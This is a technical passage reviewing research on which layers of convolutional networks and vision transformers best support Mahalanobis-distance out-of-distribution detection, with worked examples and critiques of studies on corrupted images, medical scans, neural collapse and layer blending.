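A cleaner test of appearance keeps the objects and alters only the image. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this with CIFAR-10-C, a collection of CIFAR-10 test images with added blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions. They used ResNet18 networks trained with the standard cross-entropy loss. Their score was again not the Mahalanobis distance but an energy score,

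$$E_l(x) = -T\log\sum_i e^{a_{l,i}(x)/T},$$

where $a_{l,i}(x)$ is the $i$-th output of layer $l$ and $T$ is a constant. The exponential makes the largest outputs dominate. With $T=1$ and outputs of 5, 1, 1 and 0, for example, the energy is −5.04, almost the same as for the 5 alone. The score needs no statistics from the training data.

Averaged over the 19 corruptions, AUROC was 78% at the network's output, where detectors normally use this score, and 94% at the best inner layer for each corruption. The gain was largest for changes in colour saturation (57.5% to 91.0%) and brightness (56.5% to 83.0%), which the output energy hardly detected. It was smallest for glass blur (85.8% to 88.5%). Guglielmo and Masana identify the initial layers as good candidates for this kind of shift. With new classes instead of corruptions, the best layers were later on average, and the gains were smaller, at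 about 3 points on near-OOD data and 5 on far-OOD data.

These figures are upper limits because Guglielmo and Masana chose the best of a network's dozens of layers knowing which images were OOD. They chose the direction of the score the same way, since at some of the best layers OOD images had lower energy than ID images, the opposite of what the method assumes. An AUROC of 10% therefore counts as 90%. Direction is less of a problem for the Mahalanobis distance, which squares offsets from the mean and so grows whether a feature rises or falls. The study is good evidence that inner layers contain information about corruptions, but it doesn't show how well a Mahalanobis score would extract it.

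### Squares, rings and pacemakers

Anthony and Kamnitsas measured the Mahalanobis score at every depth of a ResNet18. They treated each convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, residual addition and pooling step as a separate module. After each module, they averaged the channels, fitted the class means and covariances, and calculated the AUROC.

In their first experiment, they trained the network on chest X-rays to distinguish enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, and held out a tenth of the images. They pasted a grey square at a random position in each held-out image and tested whether the score separated the marked images from the unmarked ones. Both groups had the same patients and diseases, so the images differed only in the square.

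Squares covering 10% of the image were easier to detect than squares covering 5%. Detection was best in the earlier layers and poor at the last hidden layer. When Anthony and Kamnitsas pasted in a white ring instead, AUROC peaked at a different depth. They also fitted layer weights for each mark separately, and the ideal weights for one mark worsened detection of the other. This contradicts a fixed best layer more directly than a comparison of datasets could, because the network, training images and test patients stayed the same.

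Anthony and Kamnitsas then tested real cases. For the pacemaker test described earlier, they labelled half of the frontal scans by hand, because CheXpert's "support devices" label doesn't separate pacemakers from tubes and catheters. In another experiment, they trained the lung-fluid network on men's scans only and used women's scans as OOD data, with no devices in either group. They repeated both experiments with a VGG16.

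| Network | OOD scans | AUROC at the last hidden layer | AUROC at the best module |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Pacemakers | 57.1% | 75.1% (module 51) |
| ResNet18 | Women | 55.6% | 72.2% (module 44) |
| VGG16 | Pacemakers | 55.8% | 76.4% (module 40) |
| VGG16 | Women | 55.2% | 76.3% (module 43) |

In all four cases the last hidden layer performed only a little better than guessing, and an inner module scored 17 to 21 points higher. These inner modules were in the later parts of the network. Anthony and Kamnitsas divided each network into four successive parts and found that the ResNet18 detected pacemakers best in the fourth part and women's scans best in the third. The VGG16 detected both best in the fourth part. For pacemakers in the ResNet18, the combined scores within each part gave AUROCs of 61.9%, 66.2%, 69.6% and 76.1%, from shallow to deep. Detection then fell at the last hidden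 layer, which did slightly worse than the first part.

Early layers are therefore not always best, even for shifts that leave the diagnosis unchanged. A network may need several layers to combine edges into features that respond to a pacemaker's metal case and wires, or to the anatomical differences between women's and men's scans. Detecting a plain grey square requires much less processing.

The pacemaker result also helps narrow down why the last hidden layer fails. The fourth stage of a ResNet18 has 512 channels throughout, the last hidden layer has 512 features, and the detector fits both with the same training scans. Neither dilution in a wider layer nor a larger covariance matrix can explain the fall from 75.1% to 57.1% between module 51 and the end. The last few nonlinear steps must have either reduced the pacemaker's effect relative to the ordinary variation between scans, as the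 brightness example would predict, or made the features fit the Gaussian model less well.

Anthony and Kamnitsas used the OOD scans to pick the best module, and they call the result a theoretical upper bound. An AUROC of 75% is also still modest.

The best layer also depends on the type of image. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) compares the layers of UniMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with text, using a score based on that matching instead of a distance. Early layers detected shifts best in microscope images of tissue, where fine texture matters most, and middle layers did best in brain MRI, where anatomy gives the image more structure.

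### Different scanners in three-dimensional imaging

Very early features are a plausible choice for MRI, because the same tissue can have different intensities at different hospitals. *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones* (Shirokikh, Zakazov and colleagues, 2020) studied a network that outlines the brain in MRI scans. The network's surface Dice score, which measures how well two outlines agree on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.85 and 0.89 on scans from familiar sites but fell as low as 0.09 on scans from other sites.

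They then retrained parts of the network with labelled scans from the new site. Retraining the first layers worked much better than retraining the last ones in almost all cases, and it beat retraining the whole network when labelled scans were very scarce. This experiment tested repair rather than detection, but it also indicates that the new site changed what the first layers produced, since adjusting those layers fixed much of the damage. *Anatomy of Domain Shift Impact on U-Net Layers in MRI Segmentation* (2021) describes such shifts as different intensity profiles over similar high-level structures.

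This finding is compatible with the common rule in transfer learning that early features are generic and late ones specific. An edge filter is generic because it is useful on images from any scanner, but its output is still larger on a high-contrast scan than on a low-contrast one, and a Mahalanobis score measures that output. *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2024) recounts that researchers used to retrain the last layers because of this rule, until studies of individual layers found the earlier ones more sensitive to a change of domain.

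#### Detection from pixel intensities alone

Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) argued in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* that if the first layers hold the most information about the scanner, the image itself, which they call the "zeroth" layer, might hold enough. Their method brings all scans to the same resolution and intensity range, then counts how many of a scan's voxels (three-dimensional pixels) fall into each intensity bin. This histogram is the feature vector. The method reduces its dimensionality, keeping 99.99% of the variance, and computes either a Mahalanobis distance or the distance to the nearest training scan.

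They compared it with six detectors that use neural networks. The strongest were SVD, which summarises a segmentation network's features by their singular values and measures the distance to the nearest training scan, and MOOD-1, a network trained to find artificial defects. The ID data were chest CT scans with lung nodules in one half of the benchmark and brain MRI scans with a tumour of the hearing nerve in the other. The table gives FPR95, where lower is better.

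| ID data | OOD data | Histogram with Mahalanobis distance | SVD | MOOD-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | Head CT | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Chest CT | Liver CT | 64% | 13% | 56% |
| Chest CT | Chest CT from other scanners | 85% | 89% | 73% |
| Brain MRI | Brain MRI from other scanners | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Brain MRI | Simulated patient motion | 0% | 58% | 73% |
| Brain MRI | Noise, blur or contrast change in one region | 47% | 33% | 30% |

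Across all the MRI tests, the histogram with Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average FPR95, at 7%, compared with 21% for SVD. On CT it averaged 58%, worse than SVD at 42% and MOOD-1 at 36%. The nearest-neighbour version averaged 43% on CT and had the best average over the whole benchmark.

The results of the two scanner tests probably differ because of the units. CT machines report intensities on a calibrated scale, so a different machine need not change the histogram much, but MRI has no such scale. Like the channel averages, the histogram ignores position and changes little when a defect is small.

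Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that many shifts in medical scans are simple intensity changes that deep detectors miss. They didn't test a Mahalanobis score at different depths of one network, so their results don't show that its early layers would have matched the histogram. Their results are still a useful check on other studies, because a detector can do well on a benchmark that a histogram solves without recognising anything more complicated. How easily a shift was detected was also a poor indicator of how much it harmed segmentation. The MRI scanner change that the histogram detected perfectly lowered the segmentation network's Dice score only from 0.92 to 0.89, while the CT scanner change that it mostly missed lowered the score from 0.50 to 0.18.

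#### The middle of a segmentation network

Covid-19 gave researchers a practical reason to look for such failures. In *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently*, Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues (2021) worked with a network that outlines diseased areas in lung CT scans. The network is a U-Net, whose encoder compresses the scan step by step and whose decoder expands the result back to full size. They measured the Mahalanobis distance on encoder features, using one Gaussian for all the training data because a segmentation network has no image classes. Their method had an FPR95 of 5.0% on scans from other sources, compared with 18.3% for the next best method.

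The follow-up by González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, compared several network depths. One set of OOD scans came from two other public collections. The other consisted of ID test scans with simulated artefacts, such as blur and noise, or with geometric changes, such as rotation and scaling. The last column of the table is derived from the error rates in the paper.

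| Convolutional features from | AUROC, other collections | AUROC, altered scans | ID test scans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First encoder block | 81% | 21% | about 0% |
| Sixth encoder block | 96% | 86% | about 86% |
| First decoder block | 96% | 84% | about 88% |
| Last decoder block | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The middle of the network, where the encoder ends and the decoder begins, was clearly best for detecting OOD scans. González and colleagues infer that these scans don't produce sufficiently different patterns near the input or the output. If so, this would be a strong counterexample to the idea that early layers catch changes in appearance, because early filters should register blur and noise.

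The last column suggests another explanation, that the covariance was poorly estimated. The threshold was set on training scans to accept 95% of ID scans, but at the first and last blocks it rejected practically every new ID scan as well, which is a typical result of such errors. They are likely here because the method keeps up to 10,000 numbers per image patch instead of one average per channel. The scores are also capped at twice the largest training score. If all test scans exceeded that cap, they would tie, and AUROC would be exactly 50%, as it was at the last block.

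The 21% at the first block means that altered scans usually scored as more typical than the originals. A badly estimated covariance could explain this too, since it magnifies noise, and blurring removes some of that noise along with fine detail. The comparison therefore shows where this detector works, but not whether the first block lacks information about the artefacts. A fairer test would use the same small number of features at each depth.

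González and colleagues also tested layers at three depths of a HighResNet, a segmentation network without an encoder-decoder structure. The earliest layer had the highest AUROC on the other collections, 94%, compared with 84% for the latest. They still preferred the latest layer because it had the lower detection error, which also counts rejected ID scans. With thresholds set on the training scans, the earliest layer accepted only about 6% of new ID scans and the latest about 26%.

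## Why late layers suit new classes, and where they fail

A new kind of object usually has the same sorts of edges, colours and textures as familiar objects, but in a different arrangement, and averaging over positions discards most of the arrangement. For example, a square outline and a hash sign both consist of two horizontal and two vertical strokes. If all the strokes have the same length, early filters for horizontal and vertical edges each have almost the same average output on both shapes. A Mahalanobis score computed from these averages barely separates the shapes.

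A later filter can combine the two edge maps and respond wherever the ends of two strokes meet. The square has four such places and the hash sign has none, so their averages differ clearly after a ReLU. If a new class differs from the known ones mainly in how its parts fit together, a detector that uses averaged features needs a layer late enough to contain such combinations.

### How class differences grow with depth

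Most classes also differ in their early-layer averages, but the differences are small and spread over many channels. Suppose a new class differs from the nearest known class by half a standard deviation in each of 16 independent channels of a 128-channel layer. This adds 4 to the average squared distance, which gives an AUROC of only about 57% under the Gaussian assumptions of the dilution example.

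A linear step could combine the 16 differences into one feature with an offset of two standard deviations, but it can't increase the distance. If nonlinear steps also cut that feature's ordinary variation to a third, the offset becomes six standard deviations. This adds 36 to the squared distance and raises AUROC to about 78%, even in a layer with 512 channels. Training for classification encourages this, because known classes are easier to separate if they differ strongly in a few directions and vary little within each class.

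Class information was about as concentrated as it could be in the penultimate features that Kamoi and Kobayashi examined. Nine of the 512 principal directions were enough for the network's full accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the differences between ten class means can span at most nine directions.

*MahaVar* describes a difference between ID and OOD images that helps detection. For CIFAR images and a ResNet18, a typical ID image lies close to one class mean and far from the others, while an OOD image tends to have a less distinct nearest class because it shares some features with several classes and fully matches none. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) compares a range of network designs and reports that most detect OOD images best near the final layer.

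### Neural collapse

The same training can also make a new class harder to detect. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied networks that kept training after they classified every training image correctly. The features of each class shrank towards the class mean until they hardly varied. Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse. The class means also became equally far apart, the classifier's weights lined up with them, and the network in effect picked the class with the nearest mean.

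How well the Mahalanobis score detects a new class depends on whether training shrinks the new class's distance from the known classes as much as it shrinks their spread. Suppose a known class has a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and a new class lies 4 units from its mean in that direction, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 16. Training then reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. If the new class stays 4 units away, its squared distance grows to 1,600. If it moves to 0.4 units away, the squared distance is still 16, because the offset and the standard deviation shrank by the same factor. If it moves to 0.1 units away, the squared distance falls to 1, and the new class looks like an ordinary example of the known one.

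Researchers call this last outcome feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a network without constraints on its features can map ID and OOD inputs to the same location. A detector that uses only those features can't tell them apart. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a mouse. At an earlier layer the mouse's features still differ clearly from a cat's, but by the penultimate layer the difference has almost vanished, and the network labels the mouse a cat. Training didn't require it to keep the information that distinguishes mice from cats.

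Neural collapse on the training images doesn't always extend to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a ResNet18 whose features collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images. This matters for the Mahalanobis score because its covariance comes from the training images. If the standard deviation in some direction is 0.1 for training images and 0.3 for new ID images, the new images' squared distances in that direction are nine times as large on average. The detector then has more trouble telling OOD images from new ID images.

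Collapse may also partly explain why late layers respond weakly to changes in appearance. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) measured collapse at each depth of a ResNet18 and found it strongest at the penultimate layer, even for corrupted CIFAR images. If the network pulls a blurred cat image towards the same mean as a sharp one, the blur becomes harder to detect.

### The tunnel effect

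Compression can begin well before the penultimate layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier, or linear probe, on each layer's features to find how early the classes become separable. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the probe at layer 7 reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. In a 34-layer ResNet, the probes reached 95% of final accuracy at layer 20 and 98% at layer 29. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers after this point the tunnel, because those layers compress the features and pass them on but add little accuracy.

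In the VGG's tunnel, each class contracted towards its centre and the centres moved apart. The number of directions with substantial variance fell to about ten, the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues then trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100 instead. In most experiments, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell through the tunnel. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels.

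This is good evidence that the tunnel discards information about new classes, but the probe has to tell the new classes from one another, while an OOD detector only has to tell them from the known ones. A layer that mapped every new class to the same point, far from all known classes, would be ideal for detection even though the probe could not tell the new classes apart. Masarczyk and colleagues also ignored directions whose variance was less than a thousandth of the largest. The Mahalanobis score gives these directions the same weight as any other, so it may still use information from them.

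### Does collapse help or harm detection?

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) measured neural collapse and OOD detection error at various layers of a VGG17 trained on a hundred ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers detected OOD images better, with a correlation of 0.77, but were worse for learning new classes. They then trained networks in which the main part resists collapse and two extra layers before the classifier encourage it. In the VGG17, FPR95 was 88% at the end of the main part and 65% after the extra layers. In a ResNet18, the figures were 86% and 70%.

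These error rates are high even at the better layers. Harun and colleagues also used an energy score, which has no covariance matrix and doesn't rescale distances when the clusters shrink, so a Mahalanobis score might respond differently. The strength of collapse also depends on the training data. Harun and colleagues, citing *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), list the number of classes, image resolution and augmentation (random alterations of the training images) as strong influences.

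Jimenez and Katzfuss found the opposite with a score closer to the Mahalanobis distance. They trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, and used pictures of clothing as OOD data. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and compared the penultimate layer with a layer before the collapse. For a VGG-16, AUROC rose from 93% at the penultimate layer to 100% at the earlier one. For a ResNet18, it was 99% at both. The test is easy because clothing differs from digits in texture as well as in class. The method also compressed the earlier features, so the choice of layer was not the only change.

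Both studies favour layers that separate the known classes well, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They differ on how much variation should remain within classes. Jimenez and Katzfuss considered only layers where this variation made up more than 20% of the total, and chose the one where assigning images to the nearest class mean was most accurate. In a VGG-16 trained on digits, the chosen layer had 97% accuracy and 26% of its variance within classes.

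*Don't Collapse Your Features* tests the effect of tighter clusters directly by adding a training penalty that pulls features towards their class centres. The penalty improved classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, but average AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. This is weak evidence because the difference is small, the score combines a middle and a late layer, and the final detector was trained on house-number images from the same collection as one of its three OOD test sets, though not on the test images.

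Ren and colleagues followed the plain penultimate-layer score during training on genomic sequences, with sequences from new classes as OOD data. After 50,000 steps, test accuracy was 82.2% and AUROC was 66.2%. After 500,000 steps, accuracy had risen to 85.7% but AUROC had fallen to 53.1%, close to guessing. They then used the relative Mahalanobis score,

$$\min_c M_c(x) - M_0(x),$$

where $M_c$ is the squared distance to the mean of class $c$ and $M_0$ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. The subtraction largely cancels directions in which all classes look alike. With the fully trained network, the relative score reached an AUROC of 69.0%. The late features therefore still held information about the new classes, although the plain score had almost stopped detecting them. Ren and colleagues didn't measure neural collapse, so its part in the decline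 is unknown.

### What the penultimate score responds to

A common explanation is that the penultimate score measures how well an image fits the meaning of the known classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment with CIFAR-10 and house numbers tests this. Besides splitting the score by principal direction, they replaced the ten class means with a single mean and covariance for all the training features, which removes the class labels from the calculation.

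| Principal directions used | AUROC with class means | AUROC with one overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92% | 93.92% |
| 10 to 512 | 94.05% | 93.94% |
| 1 to 9 | 88.09% | – |

Ignoring the class labels made no difference, and neither did dropping the nine directions with the most variance. Since the remaining directions classify only 20.5% of images correctly, most of what the score needed to detect house numbers lay in directions that say little about the class. (Kamoi and Kobayashi tested classification without subtracting class means, so the exact counterpart of the 20.5% is the 93.94% in the last column.)

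They also combined the label-free score with ODIN, a detector based on the softmax output. They tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-100, with LSUN scenes that had not been used to tune the detector as OOD data. AUROC was 66.3% for ODIN, 71.6% for the label-free score and 84.5% for the two together. The gain suggests that the two detectors respond to different properties of the images.

House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in both appearance and class, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference appeared in the low-variance directions. When Ren and colleagues tested new object classes, the signal was in the high-variance directions instead. The penultimate-layer score can therefore detect new classes through class-related features, but a high AUROC alone doesn't show that it used those features.

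### A new finding in chest X-rays

A good result on house numbers is also a poor predictor of results on other new classes. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) computed the Mahalanobis score at the last hidden layer of two wide ResNets, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on CheXpert chest X-rays. They used the layer's complete feature maps, without averaging over positions.

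In one X-ray test, the network learned to distinguish enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, and the OOD scans showed fractures. In the other, it learned to distinguish cloudy areas in the lung from fluid around it, and the OOD scans showed fractures or pneumonia. Berger and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis score with the highest softmax probability and with ODIN, which slightly alters each image to increase the network's confidence before reading the softmax output.

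| ID data | OOD data | Mahalanobis AUROC | Softmax AUROC | ODIN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.4% | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| Enlarged hearts, collapsed lungs | Fractures | 58.0% | 67.8% | 84.1% |
| Cloudy areas, fluid | Fractures, pneumonia | 52.6% | 45.8% | 86.2% |

The Mahalanobis score was the best of the three on house numbers but close to chance on the X-rays. Berger and colleagues first suspected the number of features, which was 40,960 for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for an X-ray. But shrinking the feature maps by pooling and subsampling lowered AUROC in the fracture test from 60.2% to between 54.5% and 56.3%, so they concluded that high dimensionality was not the main cause.

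Their test doesn't rule it out, though, because even the smallest maps had 25,088 values (128 channels of 14 by 14 positions), far too many for a reliable covariance estimate from an ordinary medical dataset. Averaging each channel would have reduced this to 128 values.

When Berger and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, the fracture scans overlapped substantially with both known classes. In the CIFAR-10 network, the known classes formed separate clusters and most house numbers lay outside them. The overlap in the fracture scans is unsurprising, because a network trained only to tell enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs is unlikely to develop features for broken bones. ODIN's much better results show that the network responds differently to the unfamiliar scans. However, ODIN alters each scan using gradients through the whole network, so its success doesn't prove that the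 last hidden layer's features for the unaltered scan contain enough information to detect a fracture.

### Which late features work well

Higher classification accuracy doesn't reliably produce better features for detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. Average AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached about 76%, the level of the standard network, and then declined slightly. Some of the most accurate networks had trained on blends of two images, which improves generalisation. Krumpl and colleagues found that this training compressed the features and increased the overlap between ID and OOD images. Detectors based on the geometry of the features were less affected than those that depend on the network's outputs.

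Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID features that predict how well the Mahalanobis score works across a range of pretrained models. The best predictor combined the number of directions in which features vary locally with how steeply the variance within classes falls from the strongest direction to the weakest. It had a rank correlation of 0.85 with detection performance. They suggest that detection requires very compact classes when features have few local directions, but can work with looser classes when there are more, because OOD images then have more ways to differ from ID images. This would explain why tightening the clusters can help one network and harm another, but the evidence is a correlation across existing models.

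The lengths of the feature vectors also matter. According to *Mahalanobis++*, many accurate networks produce feature vectors whose lengths vary much more, within and between classes, than a Gaussian with shared covariance would allow. Longer vectors then get higher scores, whether the image is ID or OOD. An image of a single uniform colour often produces weak activations and a short vector, so its score may be low enough for the detector to accept it as ID. Scaling every vector to length 1 before fitting the means and covariance removes this effect, and it consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models.

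Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on networks with different designs and training methods. The same scores tended to work best on networks with similar degrees of neural collapse. On convolutional networks, keeping only the high-variance directions improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, but usually not enough to make it one of the best. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the reverse, though both studies included house numbers among their OOD datasets. The training method also mattered. In a VGG-13 trained with a loss that rewards abstaining, the Mahalanobis score was among the best for some far-OOD data.

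These properties don't guarantee that the penultimate layer will detect a particular new class. Many new classes can't be detected without late features, because their averaged colours and textures in early layers are too similar to those of known classes. But late features detect a new class only if the network has kept a feature that distinguishes it, and ID data alone can't confirm that for a class nobody has anticipated.

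## Pretrained transformers

A network pretrained on a broad collection of images is more likely to have features that distinguish a class outside the ID set. Many of these networks are transformers, whose structure changes some of the reasons for preferring one depth over another.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. The widely used ViT-B/16 has patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. Most ViTs add a class token, whose final value feeds the classifier. In ViT-B/16, the tokens then pass through 12 blocks. Each block mixes information between tokens, a step called attention, and then processes each token separately with a small network.

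### Equal widths and a running sum

Every block of a ViT-B/16 outputs 768 features per token, so dilution and the size of the covariance matrix are the same at every depth. The shift from the earlier example, three standard deviations along one direction, gives an AUROC of about 56% at both the second block and the last. Early layers therefore don't have the advantage that a small width gives them in a ResNet. Swin-T is an exception among transformers because it merges neighbouring patches between stages and widens from 96 to 768 features, much like a convolutional network.

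Each block adds its result to its input. If $h_l$ is a token's vector after block $l$ and $c_l$ is what block $l$ contributes, then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + c_l,$$

and the final vector is the initial one plus the contributions of all 12 blocks. ResNets have residual connections as well, but they usually apply a ReLU after each addition and change width between stages. In a ViT the sum runs unbroken from the first block to the last.

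The running sum makes it easy for a network to keep early information, but a Mahalanobis score computed at a late layer may not respond to it. Suppose an early block stores image brightness in one feature, with a variance of 1 across training images, and a new camera shifts it by three standard deviations. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 9. If later blocks add unrelated content with a variance of 8 to the same feature, the total variance is 9 and the squared distance falls to 1. If they add that content to other features instead, the brightness feature keeps its squared distance of 9. A later block can also subtract the brightness from the sum.

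### The class token and the average token

A detector for a transformer can use the class token or the average of all tokens, and the choice matters most at early blocks. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so at the input it has no variance and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. After the first block, it contains only the information that one attention step has added from the patches. An early score based on the class token can therefore be weak even if the patch tokens at that depth hold much information about colour and texture. Krumpl and colleagues average the tokens when they use inner transformer layers. Averaging avoids this problem but dilutes the signal from small objects, as it does in convolutional networks.

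*OODformer* (2021), an early application of the Mahalanobis distance to vision transformers, uses the class token after layer normalisation. This operation shifts and scales each vector's entries to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and offset to each feature. Because it normalises each image's vector separately, it doesn't make a feature's values normally distributed across images, contrary to the paper's claim that it makes the features normally distributed.

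Layer normalisation evens out the lengths of the feature vectors, much like the scaling in *Mahalanobis++*. The entries of each vector sum to zero before the learned scale and offset, so one weighted sum of the final features is the same for every image. This makes the covariance matrix singular, so the detector needs a pseudo-inverse or regularisation. Many ViTs apply a final layer normalisation only after the last block, so comparing block 6 with the last layer may also mean comparing raw features with normalised ones.

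### The last layer and the pretraining data

With ImageNet as ID data and new classes as OOD data, Krumpl and colleagues' plain penultimate-layer score (MDS) averaged an AUROC of 87.1% on Swin-T and 86.2% on ViT-B/16. Scaling the features to unit length first (MDS++) raised the averages to 88.9% and 89.5%, and cut FPR95 on the ViT from 52.8% to 40.4%. The penultimate layer is a fairly strong baseline for new classes, although at the FPR95 threshold MDS++ still misses about two in five OOD images on the ViT.

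Broad pretraining makes good detection results harder to interpret. Some ViTs are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has over 21,000 categories, and then adapted to ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. A class outside those 1,000 may still have been in the pretraining data, so a model that detects it well may not detect objects that pretraining never covered as well. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz report in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* that detection can change substantially with the pretraining data and the fine-tuning method.

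The distance also carries some information about errors on familiar classes. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) uses it to decide how far to trust a model's prediction. For a ViT-B/16 on ordinary and heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs, the distance had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the model's loss, but many images with a large distance still got a good prediction. Replacing the distance with an energy score had little effect on the calibration of the ViT's probabilities and a larger effect for a ResNet152.

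### Inner layers read through the output head

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues compared single layers and combinations of layers in seven kinds of pretrained image model. These included CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, ViTs trained on class labels, and DINOv2, MoCo v3 and MAE, which learn from images without labels. The ID data were ImageNet photographs, and the OOD data were images of plants and animals, scenes, and textures.

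They passed each layer's output through the model's own final head, as if it had come from the last layer. For a classifier, the score was the highest softmax probability. For CLIP, they compared the image vector with text vectors for short phrases naming each class, turned the similarities into probabilities, and took the highest as the score.

Most models did best at the last layer, and early layers were generally weak. Some inner layers did better on one measure, such as layer 3 of DINOv2 on FPR95, but these exceptions depended on the model. Averaging the scores of several layers, always including the last, worked better than using one inner layer. The smaller CLIP models gained most consistently from averaging, MAE and MoCo v3 gained moderately, and ViTs trained with labels hardly changed. Combinations of three to six layers usually did best. In CLIP's larger ViT-L/14, longer combinations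 raised FPR95.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its layers, which differ more from one another but still tend to predict the same class. In MAE and the label-trained ViTs, the early layers gave almost the same probability to every class, so their scores added little to the average.

These results don't settle which layer suits a Mahalanobis score, because a weak score through the final head can mean either that the information is missing or that it is in a form the head can't use. The head is a fixed linear map trained on the last layer's features. If an inner layer held the same features but rotated, the head's class directions would no longer match them, and it might give near-uniform probabilities. A Mahalanobis detector would have the same AUROC at both layers, because it fits new means and a new covariance at each one, and the resulting distances don't change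 under rotation.

Some evidence suggests that the early layers do contain such information. Meza De la Jara and colleagues matched the features of a CLIP ViT-B/16 with descriptive words. Words for colours and textures were most common at layers 2 to 5, and words for objects and activities were most common at layers 9 to 12.

#### Choosing layers by entropy

They also proposed a way to choose layers without OOD examples. For each candidate set of layers, the method averages the layers' scores on unlabelled ID images, sorts the averages into a histogram and computes its entropy,

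$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. Entropy is low if most images have similar scores. The method picks the set with the lowest entropy, on the assumption that tightly grouped ID scores are easier to separate from OOD scores.

The table shows FPR95 for a CLIP ViT-B/16 with ImageNet as ID data.

| OOD data | Last layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 30.7% | 16.0% |
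| SUN (scenes) | 37.4% | 45.6% |
| Places (scenes) | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Textures | 57.3% | 25.5% |

Detection improved most on Textures, which fits the idea that inner layers help with low-level patterns. But it got worse on SUN, even though SUN consists of scenes, like Places. On two near-OOD datasets of new classes, the average AUROC rose from 68.1% to 75.7%. With ViT-L/14, the average FPR95 on the four datasets in the table barely changed, from 37.2% to 37.1%.

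Support for selecting combinations by low entropy is weak. A score that is identical for every image has the lowest possible entropy but detects nothing. In the paper's tests, random selection performed about as well on average as selection by entropy, though its results varied much more. Selecting by entropy may therefore help mainly by avoiding bad combinations. The best combinations also depended on the ID data: only four of the 50 best for ImageNet were among the 50 best for Pascal-VOC, another collection of object photographs.

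### Blending the features before measuring distance

In *X-Mahalanobis*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) use inner layers for the Mahalanobis distance itself. They calculate an importance weight for each layer of a pretrained transformer, blend the layers' features using these weights and compute the distance in the blended space. They tested the method with and without fine-tuning, on balanced data and on long-tailed data, in which some classes have many images and others few.

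The running sum helps explain what blending does. If $z_l$ is the feature vector after block $l$ and the weights $a_l$ add up to 1, the blend of all $L$ blocks is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l z_l = z_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{l=j}^{L} a_l\Big)c_j,$$

provided that nothing rescales the vectors first. The first block's contribution appears in every later vector, so it keeps its full weight, while the last block's contribution appears only once. With equal weights over 12 blocks, the last contribution counts for a twelfth. In the brightness example, blending that halves the later content cuts its variance from 8 to 2. The squared distance for the new camera then rises from 1 to 9/3 = 3. A blend can therefore make an early signal visible again without dropping the late features.

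Another option is to join the vectors end to end instead of blending them. Blending is a linear map from the joined vector to a shorter one, so by the earlier bound it cannot increase the distance to any class mean. But joining 12 blocks gives 9,216 features and a covariance matrix with about 42 million distinct entries, compared with about 295,000 for the blend. Blending loses information, but its covariance matrix is much easier to estimate and the distance is less affected by dilution.

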